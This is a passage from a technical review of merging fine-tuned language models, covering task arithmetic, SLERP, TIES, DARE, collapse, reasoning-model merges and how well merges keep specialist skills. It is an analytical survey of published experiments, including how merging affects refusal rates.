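| Starting model | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Parent A | 2.4 | 5.2 |
| Parent B | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Average of A and B | 2.2 | 5.0 |

Only parent A changed weight 1, and the merge keeps half of that change. This is called dilution, and it gets worse with more parents. With ten, only a tenth of the change would remain. Weight 2 is an example of conflict. The parents moved it in opposite directions, so their changes cancel and the merge returns it to its starting value.

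A merge whose weights are exactly halfway between its parents' won't necessarily score halfway between them, because a network's behaviour isn't proportional to its weights. Half of a weight change may produce all of a new behaviour or none of it.

### Four alternatives to a plain average

Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors and multiplies the total by a number λ:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ).

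With λ = 1/n, this is the plain average. With λ = 1, the example gives 2.4 and 5.0, so parent A's change to weight 1 survives in full, but the changes to weight 2 still cancel. A larger λ counteracts dilution but moves the merged model further from the starting model, which makes the parents' changes more likely to disrupt one another.

SLERP blends two models along an arc. If Ω is the angle between their weight vectors and t is the second model's share, then

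θ(merged) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω] × θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] × θ₂.

For small angles, the two fractions are almost exactly 1 − t and t. At 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), an even blend multiplies each parent's weights by 0.5006 instead of 0.5. SLERP therefore differs little from averaging unless the angle between the parents' weights is large.

TIES is meant to reduce dilution and conflict. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 10%, for example) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it adds up the positive and negative changes separately and picks the sign with the larger absolute total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the starting model. Suppose parent A had raised weight 2 by 0.3 instead of 0.2. Plain averaging would leave a change of 0.05, while TIES with λ = 1 would keep the full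 0.3 and discard parent B's change.

DARE randomly sets a share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, a tenth of the changes remain, each at ten times its original size, so the expected change to each weight stays the same. Two parents' changes to the same weight then both remain only 1% of the time, which makes direct conflicts rare. Task arithmetic or TIES then combines the resulting vectors.

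### Why the parents need a common ancestor

Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces one that works much worse than either. One reason is that a network's neurons can be in any order. Suppose one network's first neuron responds to numbers and its second to negation, and another network has the same two neurons swapped. The networks behave identically, but each of these neurons in their average is a mixture of both. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model mostly keep their neurons in the same places.

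Researchers check whether two models are compatible by measuring the loss along a straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the highest loss on this line minus the mean of the losses at its two ends. If the barrier is near zero, the loss stays low along the whole line, and the average of the two models should work about as well as they do.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured this barrier between specialists they had trained from small Qwen3.5 models with LoRA. It grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even when they trained five times past the point of lowest validation loss. They call this moderate, but a rise of 0.35 in the usual per-token loss means that the typical probability of the right token falls by about 30%.

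Early successes in merging came from very similar parent models. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which average the weights of models fine-tuned with different training settings, and found that the average could be more accurate and robust than a single model. In 2023, Ilharco and colleagues extended the idea to different tasks with task arithmetic, in which adding a task vector could give a model a skill and subtracting one could remove a behaviour.

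Sharing an ancestor does not guarantee that two models will merge well. CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat both descend from Llama 2, but merging them causes a large drop in performance. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites this as an example of incompatible tokenisation and architecture. Heavy training can also move a model's weights too far from those of its relatives for merging to work, as in the merges with OpenThinker3-7B that only repeated words.

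### Merging whatever is publicly available

Public fine-tunes of a model vary in purpose and quality, and nobody designed them to be merged. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested whether merging them still helps. They took two Llama assistants and two Qwen3 models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, and collected 12 public fine-tunes of each, for purposes such as Italian, finance and home automation. They merged random sets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes, and all 12, and measured each merged model's average accuracy on 16 tests.

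The table shows the average change from the starting model in points, with the share of merges that beat it in brackets. Single fine-tunes scored 1.11 points below the starting model on average, and only 25% of them beat it.

| Method | 2 fine-tunes | 4 fine-tunes | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.50 (88%) | +1.02 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.14 (85%) | +0.13 (75%) |
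| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.06 (77%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −1.75 (22%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.23 (30%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Hitit and colleagues got the best results with a version of task arithmetic that divides the total by the number of parents and sets λ to 1. This is the same as plain averaging, the simplest method. When they stopped dividing by the number of parents, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

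Hitit and colleagues found that most of the task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which helps to explain this. If n vectors of equal length are at right angles, their average is 1/√n as long as each one, or 29% as long for twelve vectors. The averaged model therefore stays close to the starting model, and harm specific to one fine-tune mostly fades, while changes that several fine-tunes share add up.

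Model Stock moves the average back towards the starting model when the parents' changes point in different directions, and here it removed almost all of those changes. TIES also stayed close to the starting model, partly because the team set λ to 0.1 after finding that larger values lowered its accuracy. TSV-Merge and Iso-C rebuild the combined change from its main directions, which Iso-C makes equally strong. Both methods moved the weights much further than the others and did the most damage.

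The paper concludes that only task arithmetic reliably beats both the starting model and every individual fine-tune. The results support the claim that it beats the starting model once a merge includes at least six fine-tunes, but the claim that it beats every individual fine-tune is doubtful. For the 8-billion-weight Llama, no merge of four or more fine-tunes reached the score listed for the best one, and the merge of all twelve fell 0.58 points short.

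For the other models, the listed "best" score is too low. The paper gives 54.5 for Qwen3-4B, but a quarter of that model's fine-tunes beat the starting model's 55.3. The merge of all twelve scored about 56.2, so it beat the best fine-tune by less than 0.9 points, if at all.

On average, the merges of all twelve scored 2.1 points above the mean of their parents. The gain is small, but it matters for forecasting because lineage averaging would have underestimated the merges' scores. This applies only to multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, because none of the 16 tests requires a written answer or measures instruction following as IFEval does.

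Hitit and colleagues also merged fine-tunes with clearer roles, three for medicine and three for mathematics. With Qwen3-8B, the merge of all six did almost as well on multiple-choice questions in each subject as a merge of only the three models for that subject.

### How much specialist skill a merge keeps

He and colleagues trained their own specialists instead of collecting public ones. They started with four base models from the Llama and Gemma families and the assistant version of each. From each of these eight models, they trained five specialists, one each in instruction following, mathematics, languages other than English, programming and safety, which mainly meant refusing harmful requests. They then merged the five specialists that came from the same model.

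They measured retained skill by dividing the merge's score in each area by the score of that area's specialist and averaging the five ratios. They also gave the merges general tests, including MMLU, reading comprehension and translation, and expressed the results as percentages of the starting model's scores. The next table averages their published figures within each group. "Small" means 2 to 3 billion weights and "large" means 8 to 9 billion. Localize-and-Stitch trains a mask to find the weights that matter most to each specialist and carries over only those.

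| Method | Skill: small base | Skill: small assistant | Skill: large base | Skill: large assistant | General: small | General: large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 62% | 92% | 85% | 93% | 98% | 84% |
| Task arithmetic | 72% | 92% | 88% | 97% | 93% | 84% |
| TIES | 62% | 93% | 87% | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| DARE | 68% | 90% | 84% | 90% | 95% | 79% |
| Localize-and-Stitch | 76% | 93% | 92% | 98% | 96% | 80% |

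Specialists trained from assistants kept much more of their performance when merged than specialists trained from base models did. He et al. suggest that the longer shared training keeps the parents closer together. The way retention is measured may also explain part of the difference. If an assistant scores 70 before specialist training and 75 after it, a merge that kept none of that training would still score 70 and so "retain" 93%. A base model has fewer of these skills before specialist training, so its ratio is a better measure of what survives merging.

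The larger models kept more specialist skill but less general ability. The team trained the larger specialists at five times the learning rate of the smaller ones, which may have damaged their general abilities before merging. The team also trained a single model on all five areas together, and it was generally stronger in those areas than the merges but often lost more general ability.

Averaging the ratios hides which skill a merge lost. A merge that kept four skills perfectly and lost the fifth completely would score 80%, close to many of the real results. Safety is a likely skill to lose this way, because only one of the five parents was trained to refuse harmful requests.

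Kozodoi and colleagues measured refusals directly in Qwen3.5 models, using the same five areas. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the merged models refused when each specialist was trained to its lowest validation loss.

| Method | 0.8 billion weights | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 7.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 |
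| DARE with TIES | 19.0 | 37.5 | 53.5 |

Averaging the five parents shrinks the safety specialist's changes to a fifth of their original size, while TIES keeps large changes closer to full strength, even if the other four parents did not make them. The averaged merges refused less than half as often as the TIES merges, which is consistent with averaging diluting the safety specialist's changes.

The best method also depended on how long the specialists had trained. On the other four skills, averaging lost 14 to 23 points when the specialists trained for five times the usual number of steps. TIES did best with specialists trained past their own optimum, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES filters out noise from overtraining and keeps the useful changes.

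Their advice to overtrain specialists before using TIES does not hold everywhere. When the specialists were trained three times as long, refusals rose to 68.5% in the largest merge but fell to 16.5% in the mid-sized one. An earlier study by Horoi and colleagues, on smaller models of other kinds, found that overtraining harmed TIES merges too.

### When merging collapses

Some combinations of models fail whichever merging method a developer chooses. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight copies of each of several models, each copy on a different short language task, and then merged the eight copies. The table shows accuracy on four of the tasks for Qwen2.5-7B.

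| Task | Specialist | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 95.3 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 64.4 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Does a sentence follow once its pronoun is resolved? (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 |

The size of the loss varied greatly between tasks (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) but not detectably between methods (p = 0.575). Collapse was also common when the team merged 25 random groups of eight public LoRA fine-tunes of another model, Mistral-7B. In about two-thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group kept the loss on every task within 10%.

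The merged models may still have the underlying skills despite these failures. WNLI has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A score of 20% means that the model often gave the opposite answer or one that the marking program did not accept. On QQP, about 63% of the question pairs have different meanings, so a model that always answered "no" would score 63.2, the same as all three methods. Merging may have disrupted the choice of answer more than the understanding behind it, much as fine-tuning can hide facts that a model still stores.

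Cao and colleagues trace collapse to differences between the parents' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network computes while it processes a text. Let Δ be the distance between the hidden states of the two most different parents, averaged over many inputs. A merged model has only one set of hidden states, so it must be at least Δ/2 away from one of those parents. In the same way, if two towns are 100 kilometres apart, every place is at least 50 kilometres from one of them. The squared error for the worse-served parent is therefore at least

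Δ² / 4,

and no merging method can do better. The paper also proves that some weighted average achieves an error of at most Δ² × d / (2(d + 1)), where d is the number of dimensions, which comes to just under half of Δ². That proof assumes that every weighted average of the parents has a low loss, and parents that met this condition would be unlikely to collapse in the first place.

The lower limit holds without that assumption, but it applies to internal states, not test scores. A merged model could differ internally from both parents and still answer correctly.

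The experiments give the idea some support. Across merges of all 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B specialists, the distance between hidden states was significantly related to the loss for four of the five merging methods, all except DARE. Four measures of conflict between the weights, such as how often the parents' changes had opposite signs, showed no significant relation for any method.

However, WNLI had both unusually distant hidden states and the worst losses, so this one task may account for much of the relation between distance and loss. Another test used the distance measure to replace one task in a group of eight, and the worst loss fell from 71% to 18%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replaced task was the one that had collapsed.

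### More information inside, but no better answers

Hidden states can also contain information that a model does not use well. In *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, Sigrist and Waldis (2025) merged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with its math relative and its coding relative. They ran all the leaderboard's tests except IFEval, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical properties from each model's last layer. For example, if a probe can identify the subject of a sentence from the hidden states, those states must contain that information.

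The merges scored between their parents on most of the leaderboard's tests. The exception was the hardest level of MATH, where they scored below both. But probes could often recover more information about word forms and sentence structure from a merge than from either parent. Nearly every merging method had this effect on the Instruct and Math pair.

The probe scores for word forms and sentence structure correlated only weakly with the leaderboard scores, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.33. Merging can therefore preserve or even combine what the parents represent while making the answers worse. This doesn't prove that a merge with a low MATH score still had its parents' mathematical ability, because a probe shows only that information is present, and grammar is quite different from the skills that the leaderboard measures.

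SLERP did best in these tests and plain averaging also did well, while TIES and its combination with DARE often scored below both parents. Sigrist and Waldis suggest that SLERP preserves the geometry of the weights better because it follows an arc. TIES did well in Kozodoi and colleagues' experiments, however, so no method is best for all parents and settings.

### Does a merge score between its parents?

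The most direct evidence on individual abilities comes from *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (Heyrani Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, 2025). They merged three older models fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B, one each for instruction following, mathematics and code. Merging each pair with five methods gives 15 two-parent merges. The table counts where the merges' scores fell relative to those of their parents, treating a tie with one parent as "between".

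| Test | Below both parents | Between them | Above both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instruction following) | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| HumanEval (code) | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Instruction following fits the rule best. The instruction and mathematics specialists scored 35.7 and 21.6 on IFEval, and their merges scored between 30.8 and 34.0, above the parents' average. The exception was a TIES merge of the instruction and code specialists. It scored 24.5 on IFEval, slightly below both parents, and only 5.4 on GSM8K, where the parents had scored 43.4 and 24.1.

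On MMLU, most merges scored slightly outside the range between their parents' scores. The parents were at most 1.5 points apart, so even a tiny change could put a merge outside that range. Every merge stayed within 1.5 points of its nearer parent. For knowledge tests, it is safer to predict that a merge will score close to its parents than between them, as long as the merge has not collapsed.

The rule is a poor guide to written mathematics, where merges scored both above and below the range of their parents. Every merge of the code and mathematics specialists beat both parents on GSM8K and the full MATH test. On GSM8K, the merges scored 62.6 to 64.7, against the mathematics specialist's 59.1. But in Sigrist and Waldis's experiments with Qwen2.5, the merges scored below both parents on the hardest MATH problems.

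Merging can badly damage coding ability. The instruction specialist solved 44 of HumanEval's 164 problems and the mathematics specialist solved 25, but their task-arithmetic merge solved only 7. Both versions with DARE also solved fewer than either parent. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues then moved the merge's most heavily used weights back towards the starting model. The adjusted merge solved 14 problems, still fewer than either parent, and its GSM8K score rose from 54.2 to 61.3. Merging had probably moved some important weights too far from their starting values.

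These 15 merges share three parents from one model family, so the counts may not apply to newer models. The rule also becomes less informative as the number of parents grows. A merge of five specialists that refuses a quarter of harmful requests may well score between its best and worst parents on safety, but that would not help a developer who added the safety specialist to make the model refuse such requests.

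## Merging instruction-tuned models with reasoning and specialist models

Developers who merge an assistant with a specialist usually want only the assistant's ability to follow instructions from the assistant. Subtracting the base model's weights from the assistant's leaves everything that post-training changed. If instruction following is a separable part of that difference, adding the difference to another model derived from the same base should transfer the ability without harming that model's existing strengths.

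### Adding post-training to a specialist

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tested this idea on models for languages other than English. They took an assistant's task vector, which they call a chat vector (τ), and added it to a specialist from the same base model:

θ(new) = θ(specialist) + τ.

This is task arithmetic with both models' changes at full strength, so it avoids the dilution that comes with averaging.

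The main specialist was Llama-2-13B after continued pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. GPT-4 gave each model's answers to 80 translated questions scores out of 10.

| Steps, in order | Score |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, chat vector | 7.03 |
| Continued pretraining, SFT on Chinese instructions | 6.13 |
| Continued pretraining, SFT, chat vector | 7.37 |
| Chat model first, then continued pretraining and SFT | 6.46 |

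The models in the last two rows combine the same Chinese training and chat post-training in a different order. Training the chat model further on Chinese probably undid some of its post-training, while adding the vector at the end kept it intact. Toxicity scores on Chinese prompts are consistent with this. Adding the vector lowered the specialist's average from 0.16 to 0.07, while the chat model scored 0.11 after the same continued pretraining.

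Half a vector can transfer much less than half of the benefit, or nearly all of it. For another Chinese specialist, the score was 7.07 with the full vector and 4.61 with half of it. After that specialist learned to follow Chinese instructions through SFT, the score was 7.86 with the full vector and 7.89 with half.

*Mortgage Language Model* (2025) uses the same subtraction for mortgage finance and calls the result an instruction residual. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) also subtracts a pretrained model from a post-trained one, then multiplies the difference by a chosen factor and adds it to a Japanese model.

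The chat vector also carries habits that have little to do with following instructions. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two Qwen3 base models on 784 million tokens, chosen mainly to teach Cantonese and knowledge of Hong Kong. They then added chat vectors from official Qwen3 models. On multiple-choice tests, the 8-billion-parameter merge scored 69.5, about two points above the model that supplied its vector. The 30-billion-parameter merge scored 74.4, about two points below the reasoning model that supplied its vector. Most of that loss was on the English MMLU, where the merge had trouble ending about 4% of its responses.

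Given a mathematics problem in Cantonese, the smaller merged model reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did. The larger donor reasoned in Cantonese, and its merged model started in Cantonese but drifted into wording shared with Mandarin. A single mathematics problem is weak evidence, but Cheng and colleagues had to train the larger model much further before it reasoned reliably in Cantonese. The reinforcement learning stage alone took 1,256 GPU-hours, whereas the merge required no training.

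### A clinical merge

Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, averaged two models instead of adding a vector. They merged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GatorTronLlama, which they had trained from the Llama-3.1-8B base model on 282 billion tokens of medical text. They tried linear averaging and SLERP, and varied the Instruct model's share in steps of 10%.

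GatorTronLlama scored 22.4 on IFEval, and the Instruct model scored 52.5. A SLERP merge with 70% of the weight on the Instruct model scored 51.7. This merge averaged 69.7 on medical exam questions, slightly above both GatorTronLlama (69.0) and the Instruct model (68.5). With 40% of the weight on the Instruct model, the medical average reached 70.4.

GatorTronLlama was built from the base model, so it had no assistant training to forget, although the paper presents merging as a cure for forgetting. The exam questions are also a weak test of whether clinical knowledge survived, because the parents' scores differ by only half a point. A merge could lose GatorTronLlama's whole advantage with barely any drop in score. The Instruct model's IFEval score is oddly low. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured 85.3 for the same model, and stricter counting explains only part of the gap. The prompts may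 have lacked the chat format the model was trained on.

Clinical writing gives better evidence. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five tasks, such as summarising a hospital stay, and measured how closely its text matched a reference. The SLERP merge did best on all five. On notes from conversations between doctors and patients, it scored 41.0, compared with 36.9 for GatorTronLlama and 36.7 for the Instruct model. It also beat a version of GatorTronLlama that had already been trained on about 410,000 medical instructions. That training took over 18 hours, while making nine merges took 40 minutes. The linear merge scored below GatorTronLlama on two of the five tasks.

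### Protecting the format of a reasoning model

Reasoning models are harder to merge with ordinary assistants, which don't use the markers around a reasoning trace. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a reasoning model's instruction following without disturbing those markers. (They are not the team that developed the chat vector.) In their main experiment, they kept DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at full strength and added an edited version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's task vector.

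The first edit protects the markers. A weight matrix W turns an input h into the output Wh, so adding a change Δ to the matrix shifts the output by Δh. The method removes the part of Δ that responds to the inputs found at the markers. For a single input h, the protected change is

Δ(protected) = Δ − (Δh)hᵀ / ‖h‖².

Suppose h is (1, 0) and one row of Δ is (0.3, 0.2). The original row would shift the output for h by 0.3. The formula turns the row into (0, 0.2), which leaves the output for h unchanged but still adds 0.2 when the input is (0, 1). The team collected the real inputs from 150 reasoning examples. The protection is approximate because changes at other positions in the text can still affect the markers through attention.

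The second edit sets how much of the remaining change each attention head receives. Using 365 instruction examples, the team measured how strongly each head connects the instruction to the parts of the response it governs (a) and to unrelated parts (u). The head's coefficient is

(a − ρu) / (1 + u),

kept within fixed limits, where ρ sets the penalty for unrelated attention. Each layer's MLP gets the average coefficient of its heads.

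The 365 examples came from DeepSeek-R1's answers to IFEval prompts, so IFEval is not an independent test of this method. The table therefore gives a separate average for the other three instruction tests.

| Model | IFEval | Other instruction tests | Mathematics (six tests) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct parent | 70.4 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 29.8 |
| Reasoning parent | 55.5 | 40.3 | 64.8 | 44.4 |
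| Task arithmetic | 60.4 | 41.1 | 64.2 | 42.9 |
| TIES | 58.6 | 42.3 | 65.4 | 46.5 |
| RAIN-Merging | 63.2 | 43.1 | 68.8 | 54.5 |

On the three independent instruction tests, RAIN-Merging closed about 40% of the gap between the parents, while task arithmetic closed 12%. Task arithmetic slightly lowered performance on mathematics and GPQA. RAIN-Merging improved both, but its ten-point gain on GPQA amounts to 20 of 198 questions and could be partly due to chance.

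Task arithmetic may score lower than RAIN-Merging on IFEval largely because of a formatting error. It omitted the closing marker that separates the reasoning from the answer in 6.4% of responses, while RAIN-Merging never omitted it. If all those responses failed but would otherwise have passed at the usual rate, the error lowered task arithmetic's score by about four points, more than the 2.8 points by which it trails RAIN-Merging.

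Removing only the protection lowered the average over reasoning and general tests from 55.6 to 52.4, while removing only the coefficients lowered the instruction average from 48.1 to 46.6.

MathIF tests whether a model can solve a math problem and satisfy the given constraints in the same response. The merge did both on 20.5% of the 420 problems, compared with 12.6% for the reasoning parent. But the Instruct parent reached 19.8%, only three problems fewer than the merge. The merge solved more problems and the Instruct parent satisfied more constraints, so neither has a clear overall advantage on this test.

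The method also improved both averages in four other pairs of models. In the 14-billion-weight pair, the instruction average rose from 53.0 to 56.3, close to the Instruct parent's 56.9. In the 32-billion-weight pair, the parents were only a point apart on instruction following, so there was little to transfer.

### When a merge damages both abilities

*ReasonAny* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from ordinary merging. The team merged the same 7-billion-weight reasoning model with specialists in safety, medicine and finance. The table shows the merges with the safety specialist, which the team had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

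| Model | GSM8K | MATH (500 problems) | AIME 2024 | Harmfulness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety parent | 69.4 | 74.0 | 13.3 | 1.18 |
| Reasoning parent | 87.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 | 1.91 |
| Averaging | 50.4 | 43.8 | 0.0 | 2.08 |
| Task arithmetic | 62.2 | 42.8 | 6.7 | 2.31 |
| TIES | 0.8 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 1.95 |
| DARE | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.54 |
| ReasonAny | 86.3 | 69.4 | 33.3 | 1.19 |

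The models merged by averaging and task arithmetic did worse than both parents on school mathematics and on safety. The models merged with TIES and DARE no longer produced useful text. The DARE merge got a perfect score on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but only because its output was gibberish and so contained no harmful instructions.

The proposed remedy, also called ReasonAny, uses gradients to choose which weight changes to merge. For each weight, the team measured the gradient, which is how much a small change would affect the model's loss, averaged over 100 examples. They kept the reasoning model's changes to the 5% of weights with the smallest gradients and the specialist's changes to the 5% with the largest. They then dropped any weight in both sets and added the remaining changes to the base model at full strength.

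Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability sits in weights with small gradients. When they added only 10% of the reasoning model's changes to the Qwen2.5-7B base model, choosing those with low gradients, it scored 83.2 on GSM8K. Adding the same number of high-gradient changes made it collapse. These results could also mean that changing weights that barely affect the loss leaves the base model's existing ability undisturbed. The base model can already solve about half of the much harder MATH test, so it should be able to solve most GSM8K problems.

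Harder problems distinguish between these explanations better. On AIME 2024, the safety parent solved 4 of 30 problems, the merge 10 and the reasoning parent 18. Some reasoning ability transferred, but less than the GSM8K score suggests. On MATH, the merge scored below the safety parent.

The comparison with ordinary merging may also be unreliable. The averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE merges with the medical specialist have exactly the same GSM8K, MATH and ARC scores as the corresponding merges with the safety specialist. Different models are unlikely to match on all three tests, so at least one set of scores is probably wrong.

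The collapse was also less severe in larger models. At 14 billion weights, the TIES merge scored 79.8 on GSM8K, compared with 0.8 at 7 billion. Lineage may partly explain this, because the 7-billion-weight reasoning model came from Qwen2.5-Math and its partner from the general Qwen2.5, while the 14-billion-weight parents share a more recent ancestor. But a TIES merge with the same 7-billion-weight reasoning model worked in the RAIN-Merging experiments, so the parents' more distant relationship cannot be the only cause.

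### A threshold in the mixing weight

In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) merged the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B, and did the same for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. They tested the merged models at many mixing weights instead of choosing one.

These parents' weights are unusually far apart. The distance between the 4-billion-weight models is 7.9% of the length of the Instruct model's weight vector, compared with about 0.6% for two earlier pairs that merged successfully. The changes are also spread across the whole network. When the team dropped half of them at random and rescaled the rest, the model lost nearly all its language ability.

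Even so, plain averages of the complete models worked at every mixing weight. Accuracy and response length changed slowly until the Thinking model had about 60% of the weight, then rose quickly. The team tested this range again in steps of 1%, with 20 runs at each step. In the larger model, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 60% and 63%. On the harder AIME 2025, it came between 61% and 65%, and on HMMT, which is harder still, it began only around 69%.

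A gradual improvement inside the model could produce such a jump, because small gains on each step add up to a large gain in complete solutions. If harder problems take more steps, they would also need a higher mixing weight. Response length jumped too, which suggests the model also switched to a longer style of reasoning.

Some merges were more accurate than the Thinking parent and needed less compute to run because they wrote fewer tokens. This happened with 80% of the weight on the Thinking model in the smaller pair and 70% in the larger one. Lan and colleagues suggest that merging resembles going back to an earlier point in training, before the model learned to write more than these problems need. The benefit may be smaller on new problems, because the team used the same short competition tests to identify the best mixtures and to measure their performance. They also didn't measure instruction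 following, so these merges may follow instructions better or worse than their parents.

The threshold may explain some of the failures in the ReasonAny experiments. Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all used a weight of 0.3, well below the level at which reasoning appeared in the Qwen3 merges, while ReasonAny applied its selected changes at full strength. The two scales are not identical, since one starts from the base model and the other from an assistant. But a merge that applies the reasoning model's changes at 30% strength is likely to reason poorly, whatever the merging method.

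### Fine-tuning a reasoning model and merging it back

In *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) use merging to repair the damage that Twist and colleagues found when they fine-tuned reasoning models on answers without traces. They first train the reasoning model on ordinary questions and answers, then average the result with the original model. They give the fine-tuned model the largest share at which the merged model still starts a reasoning trace on every calibration prompt. Checking this requires generating only the first few tokens of each response.

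They applied the method to four models, using about 6,800 Rust programming examples or 10,000 summaries of online posts. Each cell in the table gives the scores of the original, fine-tuned and merged models. The general score is the average of the scores on MATH, GPQA and IFBench, a test of instruction following.

| Model | Rust | General, after Rust | Summaries | General, after summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
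| OpenThinker 7B | 56.9 / 57.3 / 60.7 | 45.4 / 32.9 / 46.0 | 83.8 / 91.6 / 88.2 | 46.9 / 20.0 / 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6 / 50.1 / 41.6 | 51.0 / 48.6 / 50.8 | 78.3 / 81.3 / 79.3 | 51.9 / 46.0 / 49.9 |
| Apriel 15B | 62.8 / 63.6 / 66.5 | 56.9 / 56.5 / 59.4 | 95.6 / 94.0 / 97.0 | 58.4 / 43.4 / 57.7 |
| Olmo3 7B | 46.2 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 59.9 / 59.4 / 59.4 | 88.9 / 92.4 / 92.4 | 61.6 / 58.6 / 58.6 |

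Every merged model beat its original on the new task, and most general scores returned close to their starting level. But merging can remove much of the new skill. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept 11 of the 19.5 points it had gained in Rust. The rule can also only detect damage that affects the reasoning traces. Olmo3 never stopped reasoning, so the rule selected the fine-tuned model without merging, and the model did not recover the three points it had lost on general tests after fine-tuning on summaries.

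Feng and colleagues also forced the fine-tuned models to write a reasoning trace, without changing their weights, which helps to distinguish abilities the models had lost from those they had only stopped using. After Rust training, the forced trace raised OpenThinker's general score from 32.9 to 45.1, almost its original level, so the model had mostly kept the ability. After training on summaries, the trace raised the score only from 20.0 to 30.4, while merging raised it to 45.0. Missing traces therefore explain only part of that loss. Most of the general losses were in mathematics, and the average score does not show how much instruction following changed.

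Stopping training before the traces disappeared worked less well than merging after the full training. In five of the six cases where traces were at risk, they began to disappear within the first quarter of training, before the models had learned much. Merging added about five minutes and less than $0.30 on average.

### What decides whether a merge works

The mixing weight matters most in these experiments. Reasoning appeared in the Qwen3 merges once the Thinking model had 60% to 70% of the weight. In the clinical merges, the assistant model had to make up about 70% of the average to pass on nearly all of its instruction following. A plain average can't give both parents that much weight. This conflict may be milder for reasoning models, because they already follow instructions better than GatorTronLlama did. Chat vectors and RAIN-Merging avoid the conflict by keeping one model at full strength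 and adding the other's changes, but this moves the merge further from the models' common ancestor.

The distance between the parents limits how much a merge can take from each. When Feng and colleagues varied how heavily they fine-tuned a model across seven settings, heavier training almost always required a smaller share of the fine-tuned model in the merge (rank correlation −0.96). But distance alone is a poor guide across different models. The Qwen3-4B parents were more than ten times as far apart as earlier successful pairs and still merged well.

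The choice of weights and layers matters most when a merge uses only part of a model's changes. Randomly dropping half of the changes broke the Qwen3 models, while ReasonAny worked with a carefully chosen 5%. RAIN-Merging's coefficients for each attention head improved instruction following, but only by about 1.5 points on average. Lan and colleagues' merges did about as well as those from established methods when they took, or averaged, only the largest differences from the Thinking model.

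Answer format often fails first. Models merged with task arithmetic lost closing markers, and the larger Cantonese merge sometimes failed to finish. Some Qwen3 merges left stray reasoning markers in creative writing, though human readers did not find the writing worse. A low score after merging can therefore come from a fault that a developer could find by reading a few dozen responses.

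## Which of a parent's test results can be reused for its derivatives

A developer who fine-tunes or merges a model usually has the parent's published scores and a rough description of its training, but no results for the new model. Rerunning every test takes time and computing power, and some of the parent's results carry over. Which of them carry over depends on what the developer changed, what each test measures and how it is scored.

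Whether a parent's test results can be reused also depends on what they are used to decide. The parents' scores are often enough for choosing which model to build on, but a company that promises its model will refuse dangerous requests needs test results from the model it releases.

### What to test again after each kind of change

In the table, "spot check" means the parent's score is a fair estimate if the child's score doesn't fall much on a sample of the questions. "Re-run" means the child needs the whole test. An asterisk marks thin evidence, usually because researchers have tested few or no models of that kind.

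| Change | Knowledge, scored by likelihood | Written mathematics, code and reasoning | Instruction following and format | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
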